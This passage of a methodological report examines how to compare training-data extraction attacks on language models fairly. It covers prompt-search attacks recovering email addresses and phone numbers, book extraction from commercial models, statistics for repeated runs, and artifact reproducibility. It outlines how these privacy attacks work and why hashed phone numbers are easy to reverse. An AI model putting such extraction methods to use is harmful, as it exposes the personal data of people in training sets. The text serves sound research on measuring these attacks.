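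Extraction may be more stable between runs. In the same study, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as training data were in fact training data. None was extractable in practice, since even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Text that an attack can extract is memorized much more strongly, so it may be more likely to remain extractable after retraining, though nobody seems to have measured this.

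Even when retraining changes every attack's score, the differences between attacks may stay about the same. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tests five membership inference attacks on a small model fine-tuned three times on clinical notes. The score is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. These are the results for the two best attacks:

| Training seed | Best attack | Second best | Lead |
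|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.8843 | 0.8681 | 0.0162 |
| 7 | 0.8279 | 0.8069 | 0.0210 |
| 13 | 0.8272 | 0.8087 | 0.0185 |

Retraining lowered the best attack's score by about 0.057, but its lead changed by less than 0.005 and all five attacks kept the same order. Resampling the test texts instead gave a standard deviation of only about 0.002. An error bar that covers one source of randomness can therefore be far too small to cover another.

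To compare extraction attacks in general, a researcher should run every attack on each of several fine-tuned models and measure the differences between attacks within each model. Suppose an attack's lead has a standard deviation of 60 between models and 25 between runs on the same model. Ten runs on one model give an average lead with a standard error of about 60, because they all share that model's peculiarities. One run on each of ten models gives a standard error of about 21.

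### Ranking the same generations

Some attacks generate text in the same way and differ only in how they pick out the memorized passages. A researcher can compare these attacks on a single pool of generations, so that none does better just because its run happened to generate more memorized text.

Suppose ranking method A finds 60% of the memorized texts in a pool and method B finds 50%. One pool happens to contain 300 memorized texts and another 340. If A ranks the first pool and B the second, A finds 180 and B finds 170. If both rank the first pool, A finds 180 and B finds 150, and A's advantage is much clearer.

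Carlini and colleagues used a shared pool in their GPT-2 attack, ranking the same 200,000 texts by six measures. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) also used a shared pool to test a new ranking method based on a model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each token draws on the others. They generated 14,000 continuations with GPT-2 from short scraps of web text and scored them all with every method. The correlation between a continuation's score and its similarity to the original web text was 0.48 for their method and 0.32 for the best baseline.

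Both methods ranked the same texts, so neither could have benefited by chance from a better pool. However, the researchers calculated the correlations on only the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar continuations. Leaving out the middle tends to make correlations look stronger than they are across the whole pool.

Pre and Top-K can't share generations because they use different prompts. Giving them the same seed wouldn't help much, since the same random numbers pick unrelated words once the texts differ.

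### The precedent of fuzzing

Researchers in software security faced the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed randomly altered inputs to other software to make it crash. They usually rank fuzzers by how much code each one reaches, or how many crashes or bugs it finds, in a fixed time. Keum and colleagues based the prompt-selection rule in *Private Investigator* on an algorithm common in fuzzing research.

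In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) surveyed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen papers didn't report how many times the researchers ran each fuzzer, which probably means they ran it once. The other 15 reported several runs, but 12 of them gave no measure of the variation between runs.

Klees and colleagues ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, and an improved version, AFLFast, about 30 times each, for 24 hours per run. On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. The medians over 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing only those two runs would have wrongly suggested that AFL was better. On another program, AFLFast's median was 51 and AFL's was 39, but even with 30 runs each the difference was not statistically significant.

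"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" found that budgets and duplicates affect fuzzing results, as they do extraction counts. In one test, the fuzzer AFLFast was significantly ahead of AFL after 6 hours, but AFL was significantly ahead after 24. In another, 57,142 supposedly unique crashes came from only nine bugs.

Fuzzing researchers were slow to adopt the advice to repeat runs. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test, 55% ran fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty.

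One of the fuzzers they retested, DARWIN, had a reported advantage of only 1.73% over AFL, close to Pre's lead over Top-K in email addresses. In their own tests on 18 programs, DARWIN did best on nine, but the difference was statistically significant on only four. DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to adapt how it chooses input changes. When they replaced the algorithm with random choices, they found no significant difference.

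Klees and colleagues recommend the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the runs of both tools together and checks whether one tool's runs tend to rank higher. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it needs at least four runs of each tool to reach the 5% level. With three runs of each, there are only 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the tools, so even if every run of one tool beats every run of the other, the two-sided probability is 2 in 20, or 10%.

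Schloegel and colleagues prefer permutation or bootstrap tests. Here the bootstrap resamples the totals of whole runs, so it avoids the bias that comes from resampling generations. With three runs of each tool, a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 10%, the same limit as Mann–Whitney. For extraction counts, an ordinary t-test may be a better choice when runs are few, because a sum over thousands of items is usually close to normally distributed. Strong clustering or an adaptive attack could make the normal approximation inaccurate.

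*My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) distinguishes yes-or-no results from numerical measurements, which need different tests. In extraction, McNemar's test is suitable for comparing individual items, while Mann–Whitney or a t-test is suitable for comparing totals from repeated runs. A study that compares a new attack with several baselines also has to correct for multiple tests. Schloegel and colleagues suggest Dunnett's method, which compares one reference tool with each of the others.

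A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, so both groups also recommend reporting its size. One common measure is the Vargha–Delaney Â₁₂, the probability that a random run of one tool beats a random run of the other, with ties counting as half. If Pre's lead of 36 over Top-K were real and both standard deviations were 25, Â₁₂ would be about 85%.

Ten runs have become a common choice. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (2026) and *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (2025) both repeat each experiment ten times. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) extends the advice to any security experiment with a random component, including a randomized attack. It recommends multiple trials, a suitable statistical test and an effect size.

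Fewer runs can be enough when the differences are large. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026), cutting the trials from 20 to 5 hardly changed the fuzzers' benchmark scores or the conclusions about which was better. Schloegel and colleagues advise running at least ten trials or calculating how many are needed. They warn that a tool with only a slight lead may need far more than ten.

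## Summarising results over many models

Repeated runs can settle whether one attack beats another on one model. *Private Investigator* contains 24 such comparisons, one for each kind of item on each of eight fine-tuned models. To give readers a single answer, researchers usually condense such comparisons into the number of wins, the largest margin, the average rank or the average gain. These summaries can give different impressions of the same attack. Keum and colleagues published the counts, the number of wins and the largest margins. The other figures below were calculated from their counts for this report.

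### Counting wins

The 17 wins that Keum and colleagues report are for Pre and Fine combined. A comparison counts as a win if the better of the two variants beats the best of the four baselines. Either variant alone does this only 14 times.

Taking the better of two results gives an attack an extra chance to be lucky. If all six settings were equally good, each would come first in one comparison out of six, so Pre or Fine would come first in about 8 of the 24. A single variant against four baselines would come first in one comparison out of five, or about 5 of the 24. The actual numbers, 17 and 14, are both well above these, so the extra chance doesn't explain the attack's advantage.

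Still, 14 is the better guide to what one attack achieves with 200,000 generations. To always get the higher of the Pre and Fine results, an attacker would have to run both, which doubles the number of queries, and would need the training data to tell which run found more genuine items.

The number of wins depends on which baselines are included. When Marchyok and colleagues reran the attacks in 2026, they left out Temp and Internet. Pre would have won 20 of the 24 comparisons in the 2025 table if the only baselines had been Top-K and the empty prompt.

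The total of 17 also hides large differences between items and models:

| Items | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | OpenELM | Phi-2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| Phone numbers | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Names | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 8 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 17 of 24 |

For names, three wins out of eight is about what we would expect if the six settings were equally good. Keum and colleagues call their results for names comparable to the baselines' and point out the losses on OpenELM.

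Counting wins ignores the size of each win or loss. Marchyok and colleagues report that adding UniLeak to *Private Investigator* increased the number of extracted items in 12 of 18 cases. One of those 12 is a rise from 153 phone numbers to 156. One of the other six is a fall from 3,840 email addresses to 273, on Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on TREC. Winning 12 of 18 cases is also fairly weak evidence that UniLeak helps, because each case compares only two settings. If the settings were equally good and the cases independent, the one with UniLeak would win 12 or more cases about 12% of the time.

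### The largest margin

In their abstract, Keum and colleagues put their attack's lead over existing ones at up to 1,254 email addresses, 634 phone numbers and 5,087 names. As mentioned earlier, the first figure is a lead over the weakest baseline on Phi-2 fine-tuned on Enron. So are the other two:

| Items | Best variant | Weakest baseline | Lead | Strongest baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
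| Email addresses | Pre, 6,079 | Top-K, 4,825 | 1,254 | Internet, 5,732 | 347 |
| Phone numbers | Pre, 2,954 | Top-K, 2,320 | 634 | Temp, 2,505 | 449 |
| Names | Fine, 36,385 | Internet, 31,298 | 5,087 | Temp, 34,780 | 1,605 |

An attack can beat the weakest baseline and still lose to other attacks. On OpenELM and Enron, Pre found 1,771 more email addresses than the empty prompt but came third. By the same standard, someone could claim that Top-K, an attack from 2020, extracts up to 2,045 more addresses than its rivals, because it found that many more than the empty prompt on the same model.

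The lead over the strongest baseline is more informative, but it is slightly unfair to the new attack. The highest of four counts is partly due to luck, and an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which baseline to run. Internet was the strongest baseline for email addresses on this model and the weakest for names. It would be fairer to name one baseline in advance and report the lead over it in every comparison.

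### Average rank

Average rank is a common summary in machine learning when many methods compete on many datasets. In each comparison, the setting with the most items gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and ties share a rank. Averaged over the 24 comparisons, the ranks are:

| Pre | Fine | Temp | Top-K | Internet | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

Unlike a win count, this gives credit for coming second, but it also doesn't reflect the size of the differences. Fine and Pre are one place apart both on GPT-Neo and TREC, where Fine extracted 741 email addresses and Pre 740, and on Phi-2 and Enron, where Pre extracted 2,954 phone numbers and Fine 2,527.

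The order of two methods can also depend on a third. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) show this in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, using programs that classify time series, tested on 108 datasets. They added a weakened copy of one program to the comparison, then replaced it with a weakened copy of a rival. This reversed the order of the two original programs, although their scores hadn't changed. A program nearly always beats its own weakened copy, but its rival beats that copy less often, so adding the copy favours the original. The swap also made the difference between the two original programs statistically significant, because the correction for multiple tests depends on every method in the comparison.

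The *Private Investigator* table contains a small reversal of this kind. Top-K has a better average rank than Internet when all six settings are included (3.81 against 3.92), but a slightly worse one when Pre and Fine are left out (2.23 against 2.21). Both gaps are tiny, so it is reasonable to conclude that the two baselines are about equally good. But a researcher who adds several variants of her own attack can unintentionally change how the other attacks rank against each other.

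Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods in pairs and reporting how large the differences are. The result for two attacks then stays the same whichever other attacks the study includes.

### Average gain

The simplest pairwise summary is the average difference between two counts. On average, Pre found 153 more items per comparison than Top-K, but 84% of that lead comes from one of the eight fine-tuned models, Phi-2 on Enron. Some comparisons involve more than 30,000 names and others about 100 phone numbers, so the large counts dominate the average. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) warns against averaging raw scores across datasets for the same reason.

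Relative differences avoid this. Dividing Pre's count by Top-K's gives a ratio for each comparison, where 1.05 means that Pre found 5% more items. The geometric mean is a suitable average for these ratios. If an attack finds twice as many items on one model and half as many on another, the two results should cancel. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, which means no difference, whereas averaging +100% and −50% gives +25%. Calculating the geometric mean involves averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting the result back to a ratio.

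By this measure, Pre's average lead over Top-K is 5.8%. It is 6.8% for email addresses, 10.0% for phone numbers and 0.9% for names. The small lead for names is another reason to doubt that the prompts help much there.

### Why 24 results are not 24 trials

If the 24 comparisons were independent and all six settings were equally good, Pre and Fine together would win 17 or more of them in only about 1 in 5,000 studies. But the comparisons share so much that this figure greatly overstates the evidence.

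Each fine-tuned model provides three of the results, all from the same emails. A memorized signature may contain a name, an email address and a phone number, so an attack that extracts the signature does better on all three. There are only two email collections, and both appear with every model. Keum and colleagues also chose their prompts using GPT-Neo as the surrogate and used the same prompts on all four kinds of model. If that search happened to find unusually good prompts, Pre would do better on all four.

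For a given model and dataset, results for the different kinds of item seem to be correlated. On Enron, Pre does worse than Top-K for all three kinds with OpenELM, but with Phi-2 it does better by 26% for email addresses and 27% for phone numbers.

In the extreme case where the six results on each of the four public models always went the same way, they would amount to only four trials. Pre and Fine won most of the comparisons on three of the four models. If the settings were equally good, they would do at least that well about 11% of the time, or one time in nine. The true probability of results this strong arising by chance is somewhere between one in 5,000 and one in nine.

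### Paired differences, grouped by model

One way to allow for this dependence is to average the log ratios within each public model first, and then treat the four averages as the data. With m for their mean and s for their standard deviation, an approximate 95% interval is

m ± 3.18 × s / √4

The factor is 3.18 and not the familiar 1.96 because four values give only a rough estimate of the spread. These are Pre's average leads over each baseline, converted back to percentages:

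| Baseline | Wins, ties, losses | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | OpenELM | Phi-2 | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 20, 0, 4 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 0.3% to 11.7% |
| Temp | 17, 1, 6 | 5.3% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% to 10.1% |
| Internet | 20, 0, 4 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 0.6% to 10.1% |
| Empty prompt | 23, 0, 1 | 12.6% | 27.3% | 26.7% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 5.6% to 34.2% |

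So Pre extracts roughly 5% more than each of the three stronger baselines, though the data are compatible with a lead anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. This result is more modest than "up to 1,254 more email addresses", but probably more useful to an auditor deciding whether to set up a prompt search.

Treating the 24 results as independent would give an interval of 1.6% to 10.3% for the lead over Top-K, which is too narrow. The grouped intervals are also too narrow. They are calculated as if the four models were a random sample of the models an auditor might test, but all four are small and two are nearly the same size. They also don't account for the prompts that all four models share, or for the settings that Keum and colleagues tuned on their GPT-Neo models. Adding new models would narrow the intervals more than repeating the attack on the same four.

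The average can also hide variation that matters in practice. OpenELM's 5.5% lead over Top-K combines a gain of 38% for TREC phone numbers with a loss of 9% for TREC names. A study should publish the individual ratios alongside the average, as dots on a plot or rows in a table.

### Comparing models with each other

Which model in such a table appears to leak more can also depend on the attack, much as the order of Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B depended on the decoding method. On Enron, Top-K recovered more email addresses from OpenELM than from Phi-2 (5,568 against 4,825), but Pre recovered more from Phi-2 (6,079 against 5,294). These counts are weak evidence about the models' design, because Phi-2 had only one pass through the emails and OpenELM had four.

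The same number of tokens can also represent different amounts of text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compares ten tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, on eight kinds of text. The amount of text per token varied significantly between tokenizers, and was about 25% higher for essays than for technical writing. The customary 50-token passage came to about 25 words in the work of Carlini and colleagues on quantifying memorization, but Cooper (2026) puts it at roughly 37 words in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Since longer passages are harder to reproduce, a 50-token test may be stricter for one model than for another. Setting the length in words or characters avoids this.

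The training data can matter more than any of these settings. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested six families of open models by giving each model 32 tokens from its own training data and checking whether greedy decoding produced the next 32. Within a family, larger models memorized more. Between families, the rates differed by a factor of up to 100, with StarCoder the highest at nearly 10% and the first OLMo models the lowest. They attribute much of this difference to the training data.

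StarCoder's training data is all code. Code and similarly structured text made up about three quarters of the sequences that the Pythia models had memorized, so a test containing only code would give almost any model a high rate. The size of the training set also matters. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same model size, but Chen and colleagues point out that OLMo 3 was trained on a larger dataset. A model with a lower rate can still have memorized just as many sequences if its training set is larger.

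Testing every model on the same text removes some of these differences. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tests 13 models with the same sampling settings on 40,000 passages from a collection of books. It repeats the test on two more samples of 40,000 to see how much the rates depend on the choice of passages. Larger models generally had higher rates, both within and between families, but Phi 4, with 14 billion parameters, had rates similar to those of smaller models. This doesn't settle whether Phi 4 is less prone to memorize, because it may have seen less of those books in training.

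### Commercial models and the limits of ranking

Commercial models are harder to compare, because researchers can't inspect the training data and have limited control over the settings. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four models that were on sale in 2025. They scored each output by the share of the book's words that it reproduced nearly verbatim and in the right order, counting only stretches of at least 100 words. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the main stage of the attack gave these results:

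| Model | Share of book extracted | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues do not use the table to rank the models by risk. They were testing whether extraction was possible, so they chose the settings that extracted the most text from each model. Two of the four models required an extra stage. Each figure comes from a single run, usually the one that extracted the most. A more intensive procedure extracted more from GPT-4.1, so its 4.0% partly reflects where the standard procedure stopped. Changing two settings made a large difference for Gemini, and the best combination for *Harry Potter* was not always the best for other books.

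They describe their results as outcomes of particular experiments and say that comparing models would need a much larger study under more controlled conditions. The results are still strong evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorized nearly all of the book, since that claim doesn't require a comparison with anything else.

They cite *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) for the distinction between descriptive and evaluative claims. That paper is about tests that try to make AI systems misbehave, but its argument applies equally to extraction. "Attack A succeeded in 65% of our tests and attack B in 40%" is a descriptive claim. "Attack A is better" is an evaluative claim, which goes beyond the tests and holds only under two further conditions.

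One condition is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of success rates, 89% against 31%, in which one method had 392 attempts at each task and the other had one. With 392 attempts, even a method that succeeds on 1% of attempts would succeed on about 98% of tasks. Repeating such a study and adding error bars would not fix the problem, because the two rates would still measure different things.

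The other condition is measurement validity, meaning that the rates must accurately measure those quantities. The program or person who decides what counts as a success makes mistakes, and may make different mistakes on different models. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the checker accepts and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected measured rate is

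t × a + f × (1 − a)

Two equally vulnerable models can appear to differ even when the checker is right 80% of the time on each. Suppose both have a true rate of 50%. If the checker accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures on one model, the measured rate is 46%. If it accepts 90% and 30% on the other, the measured rate is 60%, which is 14 points higher.

In extraction studies, the method used to check outputs can be more accurate for some models than for others. A program that finds names may work better on one model's writing style than on another's. When the training data is secret, researchers may check outputs against a public substitute, which may resemble one company's data more than another's. A checker's average accuracy doesn't show these differences, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and each attack.

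Comparing figures from different studies is riskier still, even when the measures have similar names. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper reporting that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The measure behind this figure counts any run of five words that matches the book, so its closeness to the 95.8% for Claude is misleading. It pools these matches over 100 outputs for each excerpt, which for a typical book total about 100 times the book's length. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as memorized.

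Short phrases often match by chance, and the detailed plot summaries in the prompts could have revealed some of the wording. Cooper has a stake as a co-author of the Ahmed study, but the researchers could easily test the objection by applying the same measure to a book published after the models' training data ended.

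## Reproducing published extraction results

Readers can test an objection like this only if researchers publish enough material to repeat the measurement. Many security conferences now encourage this through artifact evaluation. A committee tries to use a paper's artifacts, meaning the material behind its results, such as code, data, models and instructions, and awards badges for what works.

### What the badges certify

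Keum and colleagues presented *Private Investigator* at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, where an artifact could earn three badges. USENIX's *Badges* defines them roughly as follows:

- Available: anyone can download the artifact from a permanent public archive. The code doesn't have to work.
- Functional: the artifact has adequate documentation, contains all the key components and runs.
- Reproduced: the reviewers used the artifact to obtain results that support the paper's main claims.

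For the third badge, reviewers' results must fall "within an allowed tolerance" of the paper's numbers, but USENIX doesn't define the tolerance.

For the 2026 symposium, USENIX accepted papers only if the authors shared their artifacts or gave a good reason for withholding them. The other two badges remained optional. At least two reviewers examined each artifact, and USENIX's *Submission instructions* gave them about four weeks to resolve problems with the authors. Later readers don't get this help, so they may struggle even with an artifact that has all three badges.

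Many artifacts don't earn the third badge. Reviewers for NDSS, another leading security conference, evaluated 114 artifacts in 2026. They found 112 available and 97 functional, and reproduced the results of 70, according to the *Results* page of secartifacts, a website that collects such outcomes. Some authors may not have applied for every badge.

### How often published code works

The largest check of this kind in security research, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), is now partly out of date. It examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 came with code. The researchers spent up to an hour getting each program to work and normally ran it once. They couldn't get 56% of the programs to run. Only 20% of the programs, or about 8% of all the papers, ran and gave the published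 results.

They also followed the instructions for 19 artifacts that USENIX reviewers had evaluated in 2022, and agreed with the reviewers' badges for 15. Most disagreements came from missing access permissions or outdated software packages. So many programs failed before producing a number that random variation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* evaluated 97 artifacts that had already earned the highest badge. Even these can be hard to reuse, according to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, a news article from ISI, the research institute behind the study. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue that artifact evaluation has made artifacts better and easier to obtain but hasn't yet led more researchers to build on them.

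The 2026 artifact evaluation rules give little guidance on results that vary between runs. The checklist in secartifacts' *Tips* includes the exact software environment, the commands for each claim and the resources each one needs, but not a seed, a number of runs or a tolerance. USENIX asks authors to explain how to compare new results with the published ones, but only "if possible". The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* refers to an allowed tolerance without defining it.

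### Exact replay and statistical replication

An evaluator who reruns an attack can aim for exact replay, with every token the same, or for statistical replication, which means obtaining results that agree with the original within the expected random variation. (Olszewski and colleagues use different terms. They call exact repetition of the numbers "bit-wise reproducibility", and reserve "replicability" for studies that collect new data.)

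A claim that one attack is stronger than another needs statistical replication. Suppose attacks A and B each recover 2,450 email addresses on average, but A recovers 2,480 and B recovers 2,440 with the published seed. Every exact replay will put A ahead by 40, but with new seeds A will lead in some runs and B in others.

Keum and colleagues don't provide a way to reproduce their results exactly. They specify no seed, and they let users change the batch size to suit their GPU, which changes the sampled texts. They tell evaluators to expect results "similar" to those in the paper.

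### The Private Investigator artifact

The artifact is more complete than most of those Olszewski and colleagues tested. It includes a ready-made software environment, programs for all six attack settings, the prompts, and the weights of the fine-tuned models. Users check the installation by measuring one model's perplexity on TREC, which should be 3.6.

Keum and colleagues list two claims for evaluators to test. The first is that their attack recovers more items than the baselines in 17 of 24 cases, counting the better of its two variants. The second is that it recovers exclusive items, which the baselines miss. There are four experiments:

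| Experiment | GPU-hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Search for prompts | 600 | Prepares the attack |
| Run the new attack | 200 | First claim |
| Run the four baselines | 400 | First claim |
| Count the overlaps | Less than 1 | Second claim |

This would take 50 days on a single GPU of the kind they used, but the IEEE symposium asks for experiments that take at most one day. It accepts scaled-down versions if the authors can justify them.

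Keum and colleagues provide shortcuts for evaluators, who can skip the search and use the published prompts, or repeat only its final selection step from stored results. According to the repository's instructions, these results list candidate prompts and how many items the surrogate model produced with each. Evaluators can also run the attacks only for email addresses on GPT-Neo, which takes about 15 GPU-hours for the new attack and 16 for the baselines.

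This smaller test covers at most two of the 24 comparisons, and both are close. The better variant beat the best baseline by 36 addresses on Enron and by 5 on TREC. When some of the same researchers reran three of the attacks in 2026, *Private Investigator* extracted 65 fewer addresses than Top-K on Enron. An evaluator who ran only this smaller test could easily find that the attack does worse than a baseline, and would learn little about the other 22 comparisons.

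### How many wins would confirm the claim?

Suppose an evaluator runs everything and the attack wins 15 comparisons instead of 17. Keum and colleagues don't say how much a result may differ from theirs, so she can't tell from their instructions whether the claim holds.

The counts and overlaps in the paper allow a rough estimate of how many comparisons the new attack would win in a rerun. Suppose that each published difference between the attack and the best baseline is the true average difference, and that it varies between runs by about as much as the overlaps suggest. Adding up the chances of winning each comparison gives an expected total of between 16 and 17 wins, with a standard deviation of a little over 1. The attack would win 15 or fewer comparisons in about one rerun out of six. In practice this would happen more often, because some of the published leads are probably partly luck.

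So 15 wins is compatible with the claim. A workable tolerance would be at least 14 wins, which an attack as good as the published one would nearly always reach. If all six settings were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the new attack would reach 14 wins only about 1% of the time. The chance is higher when comparisons share models and data, but the rule would still give evaluators a clear standard.

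Setting a separate tolerance for each count wouldn't work as well. Olszewski and colleagues accepted any result within 5% of the published figure, which is practical for a survey of hundreds of papers. Under that rule, an evaluator could get 2,400 addresses with Pre and 2,590 with Top-K for GPT-Neo and Enron, and both counts would pass even though Top-K now led by 190.

The same 5% tolerance is too strict for small counts. Pre recovered 146 phone numbers from GPT-Neo on TREC, so a rerun would have to recover between 139 and 153. Judging by the overlap with Top-K, about one rerun in five would fall outside that range by chance. The tolerance should apply to the difference between two attacks and depend on how much that difference varies.

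### A claim that almost any rerun would confirm

The claim about exclusive items, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Taken literally, it holds if the attack finds a single item that the baselines miss. Even the empty prompt would pass this test. It recovered about 1,100 fewer addresses than Pre from GPT-Neo on Enron, but Keum and colleagues show that it found 138 that both Pre and Top-K missed. A second run of Top-K would probably also find hundreds of addresses that the first run missed.

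The published diagrams also include only two of the four baselines, Top-K and the empty prompt. An item missing from both may have turned up in the Temp or Internet runs.

A stronger claim would be that Pre finds more of the items that one Top-K run missed than a second Top-K run does. An evaluator could test this with one extra Top-K run. Pre could pass this test just by recovering more items overall, so she should also compare the totals.

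### The constant c

The artifact's instructions differ from the paper in one setting, the constant c that multiplies the perplexity term in the formula for scoring prompts. The paper uses c = 4 for the main experiments, whereas the instructions use 0.25.

The repository's README doesn't explain the difference, and the conference slides by Keum and colleagues show the same formula as the paper. There may be a harmless explanation. If the program multiplies the other term by 0.25 and leaves the perplexity alone, every score is exactly a quarter of what it would be with c = 4 in the published formula:

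0.25 × √(ln N / n_x) − PPL(x) = 0.25 × [√(ln N / n_x) − 4 × PPL(x)]

The prompts would then rank in the same order. An evaluator should check this by reading the line of code that calculates the score before concluding that the artifact and the paper use different attacks.

The answer matters because c has a large effect in the published formula. Suppose the rescaled perplexities of the 20 prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With c = 4, the attack uses the best prompt in roughly half of its 100 rounds. With c = 0.25, it uses the best prompt six or seven times and the worst about four times, which is close to equal use. When the prompts were used equally, Pre recovered fewer addresses than Top-K from GPT-Neo on Enron.

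### Three levels of reproduction

An evaluator can start from saved texts, from the fine-tuned models or from the training data. Starting further back costs more but can reveal more kinds of problem:

| What she repeats | What she can detect | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting items in saved generations | Counting errors, effects of the matching rule | A lucky run |
| Generating new texts from the released models | Luck in sampling, undocumented settings | Peculiarities of those particular models |
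| Fine-tuning new models | Results that depend on one training run | Results that depend on the chosen emails |

Even at the third level, an evaluator who runs the original code will repeat any errors in it. Olszewski and colleagues make the same point about their own study, which compared outputs with published figures but didn't check whether the programs were correct.

The second level is possible for *Private Investigator* because the weights are released, and the third is possible because both email collections are public. Running a new prompt search falls between the second and third levels because it tests the search method and not just the 20 published prompts.

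The first level takes the least work, but the README lists no saved texts from the target models. Such texts could help explain why Top-K and the empty prompt gave such different counts even though their descriptions are nearly the same. The artifact runs them with separate programs, so their settings may differ. With the texts and the model weights, a reader could check whether every token was among the model's 40 most probable. If the empty-prompt texts contained many tokens outside the top 40, that attack can't have used top-k sampling with k = 40.

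### Should researchers release the generations?

The main objection to releasing generations is that they may contain people's phone numbers, home addresses and private remarks. This objection is fairly weak for *Private Investigator*, because both email collections are already public and anyone can generate similar texts from the released models, although publishing them would still save a stranger the trouble of running the attack. The objection is much stronger for a model trained on private messages or medical notes.

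Researchers can restrict access to the sensitive files. USENIX allows this as long as the authors share everything else publicly, and its reviewers must keep artifacts confidential and delete them afterwards. The privacy journal PoPETs also makes an exception when public release could endanger someone. Later readers may then be unable to check the result. Olszewski and colleagues had to leave out two USENIX artifacts because the authors had shared their data only with the committee.

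Another option is to publish a hash of each item, which is a fixed-length code computed from its text. The same email address always gives the same code, so readers can count distinct items and overlaps without seeing any addresses. But ordinary hashes give little protection to short items. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern GPU can hash all of them within minutes. Anyone could then look up the number behind each code. They could also find many email addresses by hashing combinations of common names and known company domains.

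A safer method is to give each item a random identifier, use the same identifier in every run, and keep the list linking identifiers to items private. The researchers then publish a table showing which identifiers appeared in which generation. Readers can use it to recalculate the distinct counts, growth curves, overlaps between attacks and number of items that appeared only once.

Publishing identifiers while restricting access to the original texts would make most recounts possible without exposing anyone's details. Readers couldn't confirm that an identifier stands for a real training item, or see how the results would change under a different matching rule. Reviewers with confidential access to the texts could check a random sample.

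### A claim that others can check

Here is how Keum and colleagues could restate their first claim for one of the 24 comparisons. The averages and standard deviations are invented:

- Claim: Pre recovers more distinct email addresses than Top-K from the released Phi-2 model fine-tuned on Enron.
- Item: an email address, converted to lower case, that occurs in Enron's training portion.
- Budget: 200,000 generations of 256 tokens per run, not counting the prompt search.
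- Settings: temperature 1 for both attacks. Pre uses the published prompts and c = 4 in the published formula, and Top-K uses k = 40.
- Runs: ten of each attack, all with different seeds.
- Result: Pre averages 6,100 addresses with a standard deviation of 100, and Top-K averages 4,830 with a standard deviation of 40. The lead is 1,270, with a 95% interval of 1,196 to 1,344.
- Tolerance: if an evaluator runs each attack three times, the average lead should be between 1,115 and 1,425.

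The tolerance is wider than the interval because it also allows for chance in the evaluator's own runs. With n original runs and m new runs of each attack, it is

lead ± 2.18 × √[(s_A² + s_B²) × (1/n + 1/m)]

where s_A and s_B are the two standard deviations. The factor of 2.18 comes from the t-distribution for these numbers of runs and standard deviations. About one correct rerun in 20 will fall outside the range. If the evaluator found a lead of 900, she should look for a difference in the set-up, but Pre would still be clearly ahead.

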